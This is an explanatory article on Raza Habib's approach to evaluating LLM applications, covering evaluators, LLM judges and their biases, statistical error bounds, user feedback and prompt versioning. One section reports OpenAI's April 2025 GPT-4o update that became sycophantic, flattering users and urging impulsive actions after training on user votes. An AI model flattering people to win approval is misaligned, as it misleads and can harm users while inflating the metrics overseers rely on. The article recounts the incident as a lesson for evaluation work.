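# Raza Habib on Evaluating LLM Applications and Making Them Reliable

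## Who Raza Habib is and why he puts evaluation first

Raza Habib is a machine-learning researcher and entrepreneur who co-founded Humanloop, a company that sold software for testing and monitoring products built on large language models (LLMs), the text-generating AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. He led the company from 2020 until August 2025, when he joined the AI developer Anthropic. From 2023 onwards, he repeatedly argued in talks, interviews and blog posts that a team building on a language model needs an early and repeatable way to measure how well its product does its task. Practitioners call such a measurement an evaluation, or eval.

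Habib studied natural sciences at Cambridge, mostly physics, and then joined a small start-up. On the Tube to work he read David MacKay's textbook *Information Theory, Inference, and Learning Algorithms*. He told the data-software company Alation on its podcast that he recognised the mathematics he already knew, applied to how computers learn. He then did a doctorate at University College London in probabilistic deep learning, which tries to combine neural networks with explicit reasoning about uncertainty. During the doctorate he also spent most of a year working on speech synthesis at Google and was founding engineer of Monolith AI, whose first customer was the carmaker McLaren. McLaren's engineers would set a car's ride height at all four corners and measure every setting in the wind tunnel. Monolith's software used the latest results to pick the experiments they would learn most from,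 Habib said in Latent Space's 2023 podcast interview *Building the Foundation Model Ops Platform*.

Humanloop, which Habib founded in 2020 with Peter Hayes and Jordan Burgess, used the same technique, active learning. At the time, a company that wanted a language model for its own task had to label many examples, often using expensive specialists. With Humanloop's first product, specialists labeled only the examples the model could learn most from, which Habib estimated cut the number of labels needed by about 80%. Then OpenAI published InstructGPT, its research on training models to follow written instructions. A company that could instruct a model in plain English would soon have little to label. In 2022 the founders guessed that three or four hundred companies worldwide might want tools for working this way. They gave themselves two weeks to sign ten paying customers and had ten on the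 second day, about four months before ChatGPT came out.

Humanloop opened its platform to all businesses in November 2024, according to *Raza Habib*, the AI Engineer conference's profile of him. Habib wrote in *Humanloop is moving to General Availability* that the company had raised $8 million by then. In August 2025, the three founders and much of the team moved to Anthropic. Humanloop (2025) called the deal an acquisition in a notice telling customers that the platform would close on 8 September. Anthropic, however, said it had bought neither the company nor its intellectual property, according to City AM's *US giant Anthropic poaches British AI firm founders in OpenAI rivalry*.

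### The parts of an LLM application

An LLM application consists of a language model and everything a team builds around it, including ordinary code. In a June 2023 conference talk, MLOps Community's *Pitfalls and Best Practices*, Habib divided the part that involves the model into three components: the base model, the prompt template and data selection. A company may rent the base model from a provider or train it further on its own data. The prompt template is a fixed set of instructions with gaps that the application fills at run time. Data selection determines what goes into those gaps. ChatGPT fills them with the conversation so far, while the coding assistant GitHub Copilot uses nearby code from the programmer's project. Many business products search a store of documents and put the relevant passages in the prompt before the model answers, which is called retrieval-augmented generation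 (RAG).

A year later, in *Real ROI* (2024), Habib counted tools as a fourth part. Tools are operations the model can call, such as a database query or a function in the company's existing software. An application is an agent when the model chooses and carries out a series of steps, usually by calling tools.

Habib says each part of an LLM application is fairly simple, and the difficulty comes from the number of ways to combine them. A hypothetical team choosing among 3 models, 5 prompts, 4 retrieval settings and 2 sets of tools has 3 × 5 × 4 × 2 = 120 possible versions of its product. These choices affect one another, so a prompt that works well with one model may work badly with another, and a longer retrieved passage may call for different instructions. If the choices were independent, the team could start from one version, change one part at a time, and finish in 11 trials. If the product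 feeds the output of one such block into a second block with the same options, the number of versions rises to 14,400.

This is why Habib told his 2023 audience to start with the strongest model they could get, improve the prompt as much as they could, and turn to complex chains and agents only after simpler designs had fallen short. Some of his customers had built the complex version first and later had to remove it. He pointed out that with five prompts in a chain, it is hard to tell which one is affecting the result.

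### Why judging by eye fails

Ordinary software usually returns the same output for the same input, so a programmer can test it against a fixed expected answer. A language model can give different answers to the same request. Habib has said that people from machine learning are used to this, but that it is new to many software engineers.

Suppose, again for illustration, that an application handles 70% of requests acceptably and a new prompt raises that to 80%, a large improvement. If a developer tests each version on ten requests and the answers are independent, the better prompt will score no higher than the old one in about four out of ten such comparisons. With 200 requests for each version, that happens about once in a hundred comparisons. In a June 2025 interview, MLOps Community's *Product Metrics are LLM Evals* (2025), Habib advised running such systems several times and averaging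 the results, and having someone on the team with a background in statistics or data science.

More runs help only if somebody can mark the answers, and many of the tasks people give language models have no single right answer. Habib's favourite example is the meeting summary. In *Collaboration & evaluation for LLM apps*, a January 2024 episode of the podcast Practical AI, he described the AI notetaker he used on sales calls. A salesperson wants the customer's budget, authority to buy and timeline, while somebody who has just interviewed a user about a product wants something else from the same kind of conversation. This was less of a problem in older machine-learning projects, because the labelled examples a team collected for training could also serve as an answer key. Much of the appeal of writing prompts is that a team can skip the labelling, but the team then has no answer key.

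Small edits to a prompt can also have large effects. Habib told Practical AI about a publicly listed company whose staff shared prompts through Microsoft Teams. Copying and pasting altered the whitespace, which changed the model's performance in ways the staff could not explain. An edit that fixes one kind of answer may also spoil another that used to be fine, which engineers call a regression.

Together, these problems mean that a team without measurement cannot tell progress from noise. Habib said that without it you "spin your wheels" in his half of *Eval Driven Development* (2025), a talk he shared with Brianna Connelly of the legal-software company Filevine. The missing answer key seems the most important part of the argument. Larger samples, a long-established statistical method, can deal with much of the trouble caused by random variation and sensitivity to prompt wording. But deciding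 what counts as a good summary is new work for a software team, and it often takes a domain expert, such as a lawyer or a linguist, who knows the job the product is meant to do.

In the 2023 talk, Habib described two ways in which teams went wrong. Some tried a task, saw poor results and concluded that language models could not do it, while other companies were getting similar things to work. Others changed the retrieval system, then tried chains, then agents, then a new style of prompt, without knowing whether any of it helped. The first observation is more telling, because if one company succeeds where another gives up, the limits of the technology are unlikely to be the whole explanation. It also explains his advice to start with the strongest model, which he told Alation shows a team how good the results can get before it worries about cost or speed.

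He gave no counts for either failure, but he was drawing on several hundred projects he had seen through Humanloop. By the general release in November 2024 he was making a stronger claim, writing that evals were what separated successful AI products from projects that stalled as demos. The 2023 observations don't establish this, because teams that measure carefully probably do other things carefully too, which could also explain their success.

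### Evaluation as specification

Habib also argues that teams learn from writing evaluations. In conventional development, a product manager writes a specification of what the software should do, and engineers build to it. "Writing a spec is not that different to writing evals," Habib said in the 2025 MLOps Community interview, since both define what good looks like.

For the notetaker, a team can replace the vague goal "Produce a summary that is useful to salespeople" with questions that somebody can answer for each output, such as whether it states the budget and whether it says who can approve the purchase and by when. The team can turn each question into an evaluator, a single check in which code, a model or a person scores an output. Writing evaluators forces the team to decide what it wants. It also lets the domain expert state the requirement directly, instead of leaving an engineer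 to interpret it.

Habib expects teams to add to the list as they build, rather than write it all in advance. When a listener at the 2025 talk asked whether teams might get stuck polishing a mediocre design, he answered that the evals change along with the product. A team builds a rough version, runs it on test cases, notices where it fails and adds checks for those failures. That is a sensible reply, but he did not go into how changing the checks makes old and new scores incomparable. The team has to rerun the old version on the new checks before it can claim to have improved.

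Habib said in the same talk that because nobody can fully specify the product at the start, the most successful teams quickly get a crude version working end to end and then revise its parts repeatedly. He thinks the speed of those revisions determines success, more so than in other kinds of software. But this depends on scoring the product after each round, and revising quickly without a score is the second failure he described in 2023. A team that revises fifty times against the same test cases may also end up with a product that suits those cases and little else. To prevent this, Habib suggested in the interview with Alation that teams set some cases aside and not look at them during development.

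If an evaluation accurately describes what the product should do, software can search for the version that scores best. In June 2025 Habib described an unreleased Humanloop feature that would do this. The customer would supply the evals, the test cases and a first working version. An AI system would then propose a change, rerun the evaluation, look for the cause of the remaining failures and try again. Humanloop's heaviest users were spending about ten hours a week on such revisions by hand, and he expected to automate a large fraction of that work. He said the customer would still have to define what good means, through the criteria and through judgments on particular outputs. Automation makes the evaluation more important, because an automatic search will sacrifice any quality that nobody wrote a check for if doing so raises the score.

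### What he means by reliability, and his quarrel with "hallucination"

Habib uses the word "reliable" for the whole application, never for the model alone. In the 2025 interview, he described the basic problem as building a trustworthy application on top of an unreliable LLM. He wants something closer to justified confidence than to identical answers every time, and thinks the model's variability is often a benefit. In *The Great AI Implementation with Raza Habib of Humanloop*, a spring 2023 episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, he said customers first need to know whether their application works at all, and then need to get it from quite good performance to something robust enough to trust in production. How much confidence is enough depends on who will suffer from the mistakes, since paying customers expect more than staff, who will put up with some errors in an internal tool.

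Habib dislikes the term "hallucination" for those mistakes. In 2023 he called confident wrong answers "the bullshit problem", and by 2025 he was calling the term "conceptually muddy". He said that when he asked people what they meant by it, they could rarely give a definition that distinguished it from the model simply being wrong, and that the word implied some picture of the model's inner workings that they could not spell out. He prefers to say that the model is factually inaccurate.

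He has a point about loose usage, but his own earlier advice suggests that it is worth distinguishing unsupported answers from false ones. In the January 2024 Practical AI interview, he recommended measuring hallucination by asking a second model whether the retrieved documents contain the final answer. This tests whether the answer is supported, not whether it is true. An application can repeat an error from an out-of-date document, or give a correct answer that appears nowhere in its sources. The first problem calls for better documents and the second perhaps for a stricter prompt, but a team that only marks answers right or wrong will miss the difference. Habib did allow that academics may have drawn the distinction properly.

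Habib wants evaluation at three stages: informally on the first prototype, on a fixed set of test cases before each change is released (offline evaluation), and on real use after release (online evaluation).

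## Testing before release: code checks, model judges and expert review

To evaluate the sales notetaker offline, a team might collect transcripts of 100 past calls, run the current version on each one, score the summaries with its evaluators and store the results. When somebody edits the prompt, the team runs the new version on the same transcripts, with the same evaluators, and compares the scores. Somebody also has to read the summaries whose results changed, because if passes rise from 80 to 82, the new prompt may have fixed twelve summaries and broken ten.

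Habib told MLOps Community in 2025 that some customers made this part of their release process and required each change to reach minimum scores before it went live.

Once a product is in use, its logs can supply test cases, but before release the team has to create them. In *Evaluating LLM Applications*, Habib's co-founder Hayes suggested recording the requests domain experts type while they try out early versions. The consultant Hamel Husain told Habib in *Why Your AI Product Needs Evals with Hamel Husain* that he had a language model play an estate agent and make up requests for Lucy, a property-software assistant. He spent a long time on this simulator, partly because many of the requests had to mention real addresses.

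### Three levels of evaluator

In Habib and Connelly's 2025 talk, Habib sorted evaluators into three levels. At the first level, code checks can test whether the output is valid JSON (a standard data format) or too long. They cost almost nothing, so a team can run them constantly. At the second level, LLM judges are models prompted to score another model's output against a stated criterion. They cost more but can assess qualities such as tone. Human review, the third level, is the slowest and most trustworthy.

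He compared this to ordinary software testing, where programmers run many quick unit tests on small pieces of code and fewer slow end-to-end tests that imitate a user. The comparison holds for how much each test costs and how often it is run. Hayes thought unit tests were the hardest kind to apply to LLM applications, partly because each call to a model takes time and costs money. A code check on a summary may take a millisecond, but the application must produce the summary first, and a failure could come from any part of the application.

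Habib advises writing the code checks first and adding model judges and human review afterwards. Husain agreed, and said that a team that reads its data closely will usually find plenty of errors that code can catch. For example, Lucy sometimes copied a user's internal ID from its hidden instructions into a message, which code can detect without a judge.

Habib wants teams to use most of their human review to build and correct model judges, since experts can't read everything. He said in 2024 that he had not seen any team give up human review completely.

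### Building a judge

A domain expert reads a batch of outputs, marks each one pass or fail, and writes a short critique explaining why. The team uses the marks and critiques to write instructions for a model judge, then runs the judge on outputs the expert has marked and compares the verdicts. Habib would use the judge at scale only if it "correlates highly with the human judgment".

He didn't say how high, or how many marked outputs this takes. In hamel.dev's *AI Evals*, Husain and the researcher Shreya Shankar, who teach a course on evaluation, recommend 100 to 200 expert labels for each kind of failure. Between 10% and 20% of these can go into the judge's prompt as examples. The team uses about half of the rest to revise the prompt and keeps the other half for one final test, ideally with 30 to 50 good outputs and as many bad ones. The split matters because a judge will look better than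 it is on examples it has already seen.

In his 2024 talk, Habib warned that "Is this good writing?" is so open-ended that a judge's answers are noisy. He preferred specific questions, such as whether the tone suits a child reading a lesson or whether the text contains each of five required points. He also warned against asking a judge to pick the better of two outputs, because their order can affect the choice.

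Later research supports Habib's point about the order of answers. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, swapped the order of the two answers and found that the smallest judge they tested changed 32% of its verdicts. MiniMax-M2.7, a much stronger model, still changed 14.7%. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), researchers had small OpenAI models both score answers separately and choose between them. The average scores differed by less than half a point out of ten, yet the judges still picked winners, and often picked differently when asked again. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) showed that irrelevant features of an answer swayed judges much more when they compared answers than when they scored each one separately.

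Separate scoring also has order effects. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026), judges favoured scores at particular positions in the list of options, and when one prompt covered several criteria, their order changed the results. The second effect is a good reason to ask one question at a time, though asking six questions about each of 100 summaries takes 600 calls to the judge.

### Hex and the scorecard

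Habib's main example of narrow criteria is Hex, which makes software for data analysts. Bryan Bischof, who led its AI work, explained the approach to him on High Agency, Humanloop's podcast. Bischof imagined a product that answers children's science questions. One yes-or-no check could compare any statistics in the answer with those in a reference article, and another could test whether the vocabulary suits the child's age. At Hex, if a user asks for a table of data, a sensible first check is whether the agent produced one. The episode's notes contrast these narrow checks with chasing one "god metric", a phrase Habib adopted in his 2024 talk.

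Narrow checks show a team what went wrong, which an overall mark of 7 out of 10 does not. But a summary can include the budget, the buyer and the timeline and still be tiresome to read. Somebody has to notice the problem and write another check, or accept that only a reader will catch it.

Habib puts the results on a scorecard next to cost and speed. Suppose version A passes 82% of cases, costs one cent per summary and takes two seconds. Version B passes 88%, costs four cents and takes five seconds. Version C passes 80%, costs two cents and takes three seconds. The team can drop C, because A beats it on all three measures. A and B are both on the Pareto frontier, where improving one measure means giving up some of another. The choice between them depends on how long users will wait and how much the company will pay.

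### What a judge's pass rate means

A judge can correlate well with an expert and still report the wrong pass rate. Suppose, for illustration, that a judge passes 95% of good outputs and 40% of bad ones, and that 60% of the outputs really are good. It will report:

0.60 × 0.95 + 0.40 × 0.40 = 0.73, or 73%.

This judge agrees with the expert on 81% of outputs, and the correlation between their verdicts is about 0.61. Hayes was encouraged by research in which GPT-4 agreed with people more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other, but he also told teams to "evaluate the evaluator". A judge can agree with people that often and still overstate the pass rate by 13 points.

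Agreement looks even better when most outputs are good. If the true pass rate were 90%, the same judge would agree with the expert 91.5% of the time, but a judge that passed everything would agree 90% of the time.

If the team knows the two error rates, it can work backwards:

true pass rate = (reported rate − share of bad outputs passed) ÷ (share of good outputs passed − share of bad outputs passed)

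Here that is (0.73 − 0.40) ÷ (0.95 − 0.40) = 0.60. Rogan and Gladen published the formula in 1978 for estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) adapts it to LLM judges and adds a margin of error that allows for uncertainty about both the judge and the application.

The uncorrected score also understates improvement. If the true pass rate rises from 60% to 70%, this judge's score rises from 73% to 78.5%, so a gain of ten points looks like 5.5.

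Real judges can be worse than the invented one. *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models as judges of feedback that models had written on 366 faulty programs by school students. Most of the judges accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Their overall accuracy still looked high because only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the most invalid feedback, 53.5%, but also rejected about one in six valid comments.

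That was one difficult task with models from 2025 or earlier. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), GPT-5.4 had to decide whether pairs drawn from different reviews of a scientific paper were similar. On 164 labelled pairs, it correctly classified 87.1% of the similar ones and 96.8% of the others. A judge with those error rates would measure a true rate of 60% as about 54%, so a team can't assume that judges are always too generous and has to measure its own judge on its own task.

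The correction has two weak points. One is a judge that hardly distinguishes good outputs from bad ones. The denominator is then close to zero, and as *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) explains, small errors in measuring the judge cause large swings in the result.

The other is the assumption that the judge's error rates stay the same from one version of the application to the next. Suppose a new prompt makes the notetaker's summaries longer but no better, and the judge now passes 50% of the bad ones. The reported rate rises from 73% to 77%. This is a realistic worry because a preference for length is one of the best-documented biases in judges. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) lists it alongside a preference for emotional tone and a tendency to overlook bad reasoning when the final answer is right. The safest precaution is to have the expert mark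 a fresh sample whenever the style of the outputs changes noticeably.

Switching to a stronger judge helps, but it also changes the measurement, so the team has to rescore the old version of its product, as it would after adding a new check. Yang and colleagues found that no judge was best on all four of their datasets. Taking a majority vote from several runs of the same judge improved accuracy only slightly, because the judge tended to repeat its mistakes. Five votes instead of one raised the smallest model's accuracy from 46.3% to 48.2%.

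A team that needs expert labels anyway could skip the judge and estimate the pass rate from the labels alone. Lee and colleagues compared the two approaches for seven judges on Chatbot Arena, a collection of human votes between chatbot answers. With the same number of labels, human marking alone gave a more precise estimate than each of the corrected judges. On AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark, the corrected judge was more precise. The judge may therefore add nothing to a single measurement of a hard, subjective task. It is more useful when a team tests dozens of versions and can reuse one set of labels, provided that the judge's error rates stay stable.

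### When the expert's standard moves

The expert's standard can change during grading. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) watched nine practitioners build evaluators, most of them for a prompt that picked out named entities, such as companies, from 100 tweets. The participants needed criteria to grade the outputs, but grading led them to keep revising those criteria, which the researchers called criteria drift. Two participants first failed any output that contained something other than a proper noun, but after seeing more outputs they accepted those in which most of the items were proper nouns. One of the two also gave some outputs bad grades only to stay consistent with earlier grades.

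Habib's 2025 reply to the listener, that evaluations evolve with the product, fits part of this. Participants wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of failure. But they also reinterpreted existing criteria, and adding a check does not fix that. The earlier marks no longer match the expert's own standard, and neither does any judge built from them, so the expert has to review the old marks and the team has to rebuild and retest the judge.

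The study was small, and each session lasted about an hour, so it provides little evidence about how long drift continues. A lawyer who has reviewed contracts for twenty years may settle on a standard sooner than someone new to the task. On hamel.dev, Husain and Shankar advise reading and annotating at least 30 examples before writing a detailed rubric, then reading more until new examples stop changing it.

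### How much to trust a score

Even with a perfect evaluator, a score depends on which cases the team happened to test. In *Why you need to calculate error bounds on your test metrics*, written when Humanloop still sold labelling tools, Habib called it "kind of crazy" that so few teams report this uncertainty, and he recommended credible intervals. Calculating one means starting with a prior, which is how plausible each possible pass rate was before the test, and updating it with the results. With a uniform prior, which treats every rate from 0% to 100% as equally plausible, a 90% score has a 95% credible interval of about 59% to 98% if the team tested 10 cases, and about 88% to 92% if it tested 1,000.

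In mathematical terms, the updated beliefs follow a beta distribution whose two parameters are the number of correct answers plus one and the number of wrong answers plus one. The interval leaves out the lowest and highest 2.5%. Habib's code adds a half instead of one, a choice known as the Jeffreys prior, which moves the smaller test's interval to about 62% to 99%. (His written instructions mistakenly use true negatives for the second count, but the code correctly uses wrong answers.)

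A 95% credible interval has a 95% chance of containing the true rate, given the prior and a representative sample. For the more familiar confidence interval, 95% means only that the method would capture the true rate in 95% of repeated tests. The textbook formula for confidence intervals also fails on small test sets. For a score of 9 out of 10, it gives a range of 71% to 109%. In simulations for *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025), credible intervals remained reliable on small samples where the textbook formula failed.

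Habib told teams to add test data until they were confident that the target lay within the interval. This rule is too loose, because a wide interval contains almost any target. A team that needs 85% should instead add data until the whole interval is above 85%. A score of 900 out of 1,000 meets that standard, but 9 out of 10 doesn't, because the interval for such a small sample extends below 85%.

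A narrow interval doesn't protect against a biased judge either. If the judge in the earlier example gives a rate of 73% on 1,000 outputs, the interval runs from about 70% to 76%, well above the true rate of 60%.

Uncertainty also complicates the minimum scores that some of Habib's customers set. An application that truly passes 90% of requests will fall below a 90% minimum on 100 random cases about four times in ten. *Your AI Eval Isn’t a Test. It’s a Measurement* (2026) makes this the main objection to comparing evaluations with unit tests, because the total score is an estimate even though a single case can pass or fail.

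Another problem is that the best score among many versions tends to be too high. If twenty prompts each succeed 80% of the time and are tested on 50 cases, with independent errors, the highest score will typically be about 90% by luck alone. The cases that Habib tells teams to set aside, known in machine learning as held-out data, give a fairer score for the chosen version. Those cases are no longer held out once the team revises the prompt to fix errors it saw in them.

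The repeated runs Habib recommends address only the variation in a model's answers to the same request. This variation can persist even at the setting meant to remove randomness, because of how providers run models at scale. Averaging ten runs on each of 20 cases gives a better estimate for those cases, but it doesn't provide as much evidence as 200 different cases would, and it doesn't test kinds of requests missing from the set.

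### Why agents are harder to test

Habib thinks agents are much harder to evaluate than simpler applications. One reason is that an agent's choices form a branching tree. If it picks among three actions at each of six steps, there are 729 possible paths, and a test set will cover only some of them. Another is that errors accumulate. On the podcast, Habib put to Bischof the common argument that if each step works 95% of the time, reliability falls exponentially with the number of steps. If the failures were independent and nobody corrected them, ten such steps would all succeed only about 60% of the time.

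Bischof's answer was to keep the chain short and let the user intervene. Most questions at Hex need some data, a transformation and perhaps a chart, and the user can correct one step while later ones are still running. To score the agent, Hex runs the code it wrote and compares the result with what the target code would have produced. Different approaches that produce the same result get equal credit, though the team still has to look at the steps to find out why a run failed.

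Agents are also hard to test because they deal with people and outside services. A team can't test a payroll agent on real employees' pay, so it has to build stand-ins for the payroll system and for anyone the agent might question. The score then depends partly on how realistic the stand-ins are. A simulated user who always answers clearly, or a simulated service that never times out, will make the agent look more reliable than it is.

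## Learning from real use: user feedback, logs and versioned prompts

A team tests before release because it can't yet measure whether users get what they want, which is what it cares about most. In June 2025 Habib told MLOps Community that "the best evals are the same as product metrics". For the sales notetaker, a good product metric might be whether the salesperson used the summary to follow up with the customer. Before release, the team can only score summaries of old calls and hope the scores predict whether salespeople will use new ones this way.

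Humanloop built its own product in the opposite order. Its first tool for language models recorded a live application's inputs and outputs, collected users' reactions and matched them to the prompt in use. This suited start-ups selling writing assistants. Larger companies wanted evidence that an application worked before they would release it, even to a small group, so Humanloop added tests for them.

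A team that can match users' reactions to prompts can run an A/B test, giving the old prompt to some users at random and the new one to the rest. Getting a clear result takes a lot of use. Suppose salespeople rewrite 30% of the notetaker's summaries and a new prompt would cut that to 24%. The team would need about 860 summaries from each prompt to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, and more if a few salespeople account for most of the summaries. A team with a small product may wait months for that many, which is another reason to test offline first.

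### What users reveal

In his 2023 talk, Habib listed three kinds of feedback to collect: votes, actions and corrections. In 2024 he added issues, meaning specific problems that a user reports.

Votes, such as a thumbs up or down, are the easiest feedback to collect, but few people vote, and those who do tend to have strong opinions. Suppose 9,000 of 10,000 summaries are good, and users vote on 1% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones. The team gets 90 votes up and 100 down, an approval rate of 47%, even though 90% of the summaries are good. Habib still finds votes useful, mainly because a team can read the outputs that people disliked.

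An issue report shows the team more precisely where to look, but users report only what they notice. A salesperson who has forgotten that the customer mentioned a second approver won't complain that the summary left the approver out.

Actions include copying an answer, sending a drafted email or asking for another attempt. They cover far more users because nobody has to do anything extra. But they are ambiguous, since a salesperson in a hurry may send a poor summary, and one who asks for a second version may only be curious.

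Corrections are the most informative kind of feedback, because an edited summary shows what the user wanted. Habib suggests measuring how much people change and keeping the edited text as an example of a right answer. But the size of an edit is a poor guide to its importance. Correcting a budget from £40,000 to £90,000 changes one character, while a salesperson may rewrite a whole paragraph just for style.

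Habib's favourite example of good feedback is GitHub Copilot. He told MLOps Community in 2023, and repeated in his 2024 talk, that GitHub recorded whether a programmer accepted each suggestion and then checked at several later times whether the code was still there. These checks catch suggestions that people accept, try and then delete.

Neither measure shows that the code is correct. A programmer may keep code for years because nobody has found its security flaw, or delete good code because the project has changed. Checking later gives tests, colleagues and users time to expose mistakes, but some mistakes take much longer to surface. A bad contract clause, for example, may do no harm until there is a dispute. User feedback is good evidence that people find a product useful, but a team still needs code checks or experts to find out whether the product's output is right.

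### When users liked a worse model

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update made the model flatter people, validate their doubts and urge them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes to the model's training signals. It believes that this and several other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy. The votes probably made the sycophancy worse, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

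OpenAI's offline evaluations looked good, but none of its release tests measured sycophancy. In a small A/B test, users seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users had responded well. It completed the rollout on 25 April, changed the model's standing instructions late on 27 April and began restoring the old version the next day.

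The product metrics were favourable here even though the product had got worse, which counts against treating them as the best evals. Habib's mix of signals would have helped only partly. Actions and corrections are probably biased in the same way as votes, because someone who enjoys flattery has little reason to edit it and may come back for more. A delayed measure like Copilot's is closer to the remedy in OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, where the company promised to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily. But OpenAI usually can't find out whether someone ChatGPT encouraged to quit a job was glad of it a year later.

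The human reviewers did notice something, as Habib would expect, but OpenAI overruled them. The company has since said it will block launches based on such judgments, even when A/B tests look good.

Habib also recommends training on user feedback. In 2023 he praised Phind, a search engine for developers, which had used its users' feedback to train its own model. He said the model beat the big providers' models at Phind's particular task. But the GPT-4o episode suggests that if a company uses votes both to train a model and to judge the result, a bias in the votes can make the model worse while raising its score.

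### Following one failure

After release, a team can also run some of its evaluators on live traffic. In Humanloop's system, an offline evaluator received the output and the test case, which could include a right answer to compare it with. An online evaluator received only the log, so it could check a reply's tone or whether the retrieved documents supported it, but it couldn't compare the reply with a right answer. Habib wants such checks to alert the team when scores fall below a set level. Hayes pointed out that conventional monitoring tools mostly look for error codes, and a fluent wrong answer doesn't produce one. Scores can also fall when the application hasn't broken, for example because users have started asking harder questions.

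Suppose a shop's support assistant tells a customer that she can return a sale item, although the shop's policy excludes sale items. She clicks thumbs down. The application has saved a trace, a record of every step it took on her request. It contains her question, the three passages that the search returned, the completed prompt and the answer. A judge that checks whether the passages support the answer may well still pass it, because one passage allows returns within 30 days.

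A product manager reviewing badly rated answers opens the trace for one of them and sees that the search never found the page on sale items. She suspects that the search returns too little, and can test this by adding the missing page to the prompt and rerunning the request several times. If the answers are right, the search was at fault. If they are still wrong, the problem is more likely to be the instructions or the model.

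The team changes the search to return six passages instead of three and runs its offline tests. The longer prompt costs more and may worsen the model's answers to questions it used to answer well, so someone checks which results changed. If the new version is better overall, the team releases it and adds the customer's question to the test cases, with the correct answer. Habib said product managers often do this work, and that in Humanloop they could change a prompt or a search setting without touching the application's code.

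Adding failures to the tests prevents old mistakes from returning unnoticed, but it also fills the test set with unusually hard cases. Its pass rate then becomes a less and less accurate measure of performance in ordinary use. A team can avoid this by keeping past failures in one set, which every new version should pass, and estimating the pass rate on a separate random sample of real requests.

A team that reads only flagged traces will also miss failures. If the invented judge from earlier, which passes 95% of good outputs and 40% of bad ones, grades 1,000 answers of which 900 are good, it flags 60 bad answers and 45 good ones and passes the other 40 bad answers. If the team also reads 50 random passed answers, it will find about two of the bad ones, and they may reveal a kind of failure that the team has no check for.

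### How Ironclad got its agent to work

Habib's best story about traces comes from Ironclad, which makes contract software for companies' legal teams. Ironclad's co-founder, Cai GoGwilt, told him the story in *Building Reliable Agents with Ironclad* (2024). GoGwilt and one colleague, Andy, were building a chat agent that could operate Ironclad's existing software. The agent worked well until GoGwilt added a third function, and then it "just started going haywire". He read pages of logs without finding out why and was about to give up.

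Over a weekend, Andy rebuilt the agent in Rivet, a tool he had written. Rivet displays an agent as a diagram and shows the data passing through each step as the agent runs. Its debugger let them see where the model's written reasoning led it to make the wrong calls to Ironclad's software. GoGwilt also realised that adding a skill had disrupted the logic that decided which skill to use.

In his 2024 talk, Habib credited the rescue to logging and rerunning, and said that about half of the contracts at Ironclad's biggest customers were being negotiated automatically. GoGwilt had measured 50% at one big customer, for a contract-editing feature that a different team had built and launched before work on the agent began, so the figure isn't evidence for Rivet. His account of the debugging is much better evidence, because he was the engineer who was stuck and he could say which faults the tool exposed.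 It supports making each step visible, but nobody in the story scored the agent on a set of test cases. Ironclad added testing features to the tool later, according to its post *Rivet*.

Replaying an agent is harder than rerunning a single prompt. If the original run sent an email or changed a contract, the replay mustn't do it again, so the team has to substitute the responses it recorded the first time. If the new version does something the old one didn't, there is no recorded response to substitute. Even with a full trace, somebody has to find the step that went wrong. Microsoft's *Systematic debugging for AI agents* (2026) still called this "an arduous, manual process". It introduced AgentRx, a tool for locating that step automatically, along with 115 failed runs annotated by people.

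Full logs also contain customers' data. GoGwilt said Ironclad's largest customers would have laughed at a request to run their data through the servers of a five- or six-person start-up. Partly for that reason, Ironclad made Rivet open source, so other companies could use it without depending on a start-up's servers.

### What to version, and who may edit it

A trace is much less useful if nobody knows which version of the application produced it. Humanloop's *Prompts* lists four things that define a version: the template, the model, the model's settings and the tools it can call. Changing any of them, even the randomness setting, created a new version with its own history. Other changes can affect an answer without changing the version number, such as when the shop edits its returns page or a provider updates a model without renaming it.

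In 2023 Habib said teams should definitely keep prompts in Git, which programmers use to record changes to their code, but that domain experts also needed a way to edit them. In *How to Build the Right Team for Generative AI*, however, he called Git a poor solution because it alienates people who don't program. He described a product manager who files a ticket, waits for an engineer to edit the prompt and redeploy the whole application, and then finds that the change didn't help. According to a Humanloop case study, linguists at Twain, which makes a writing assistant for salespeople, were in charge of the prompts but needed an engineer for every edit.

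Duolingo, the language-learning company, went furthest the other way. In his 2024 talk, Habib said a product manager there had described a rule that engineers couldn't change the prompts. Linguists wrote them, and they were then transferred one way into the production code. Habib had heard this some months before the talk and didn't know whether the rule still applied. He told Practical AI much the same story about an unnamed large technology company, and explained that the company didn't think its engineers could assess the output. *AI Is Blurring the Line Between PMs and Engineers* contains a third version, about a publicly traded company. All three accounts may describe the same company, so they are weak evidence that the practice was common.

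Humanloop's solution was to store prompts outside the application. Experts edited them in a browser, and the running application fetched the current version from Humanloop or used a saved copy. Humanloop kept a history of who changed what, and customers could also copy everything to Git.

The argument for keeping prompts with the code is that they depend on each other. If a linguist renames a field in the notetaker's output from "budget" to "deal size", any code that reads "budget" will stop working. When both are in Git, an engineer can change them together and undo them together. LangWatch's *Prompt management*, a vendor's page, also recommends tying each release to a specific prompt version and having a colleague approve prompt changes, as they would for code. With Humanloop, an application that didn't specify a version got whichever one was marked for production, according to Humanloop's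 guide to deployment. The application's behaviour could therefore change without any change to its code.

Depending on a supplier is also risky. When Humanloop closed in September 2025, every application that fetched prompts from it needed another source.

The arrangement in Habib's third story avoids most of these problems. Product managers and domain experts at that company edited prompts in a custom interface, which saved them to the codebase. Habib's argument depends only on experts being able to change and test a prompt without waiting for an engineer, and they can do that wherever the company stores it.

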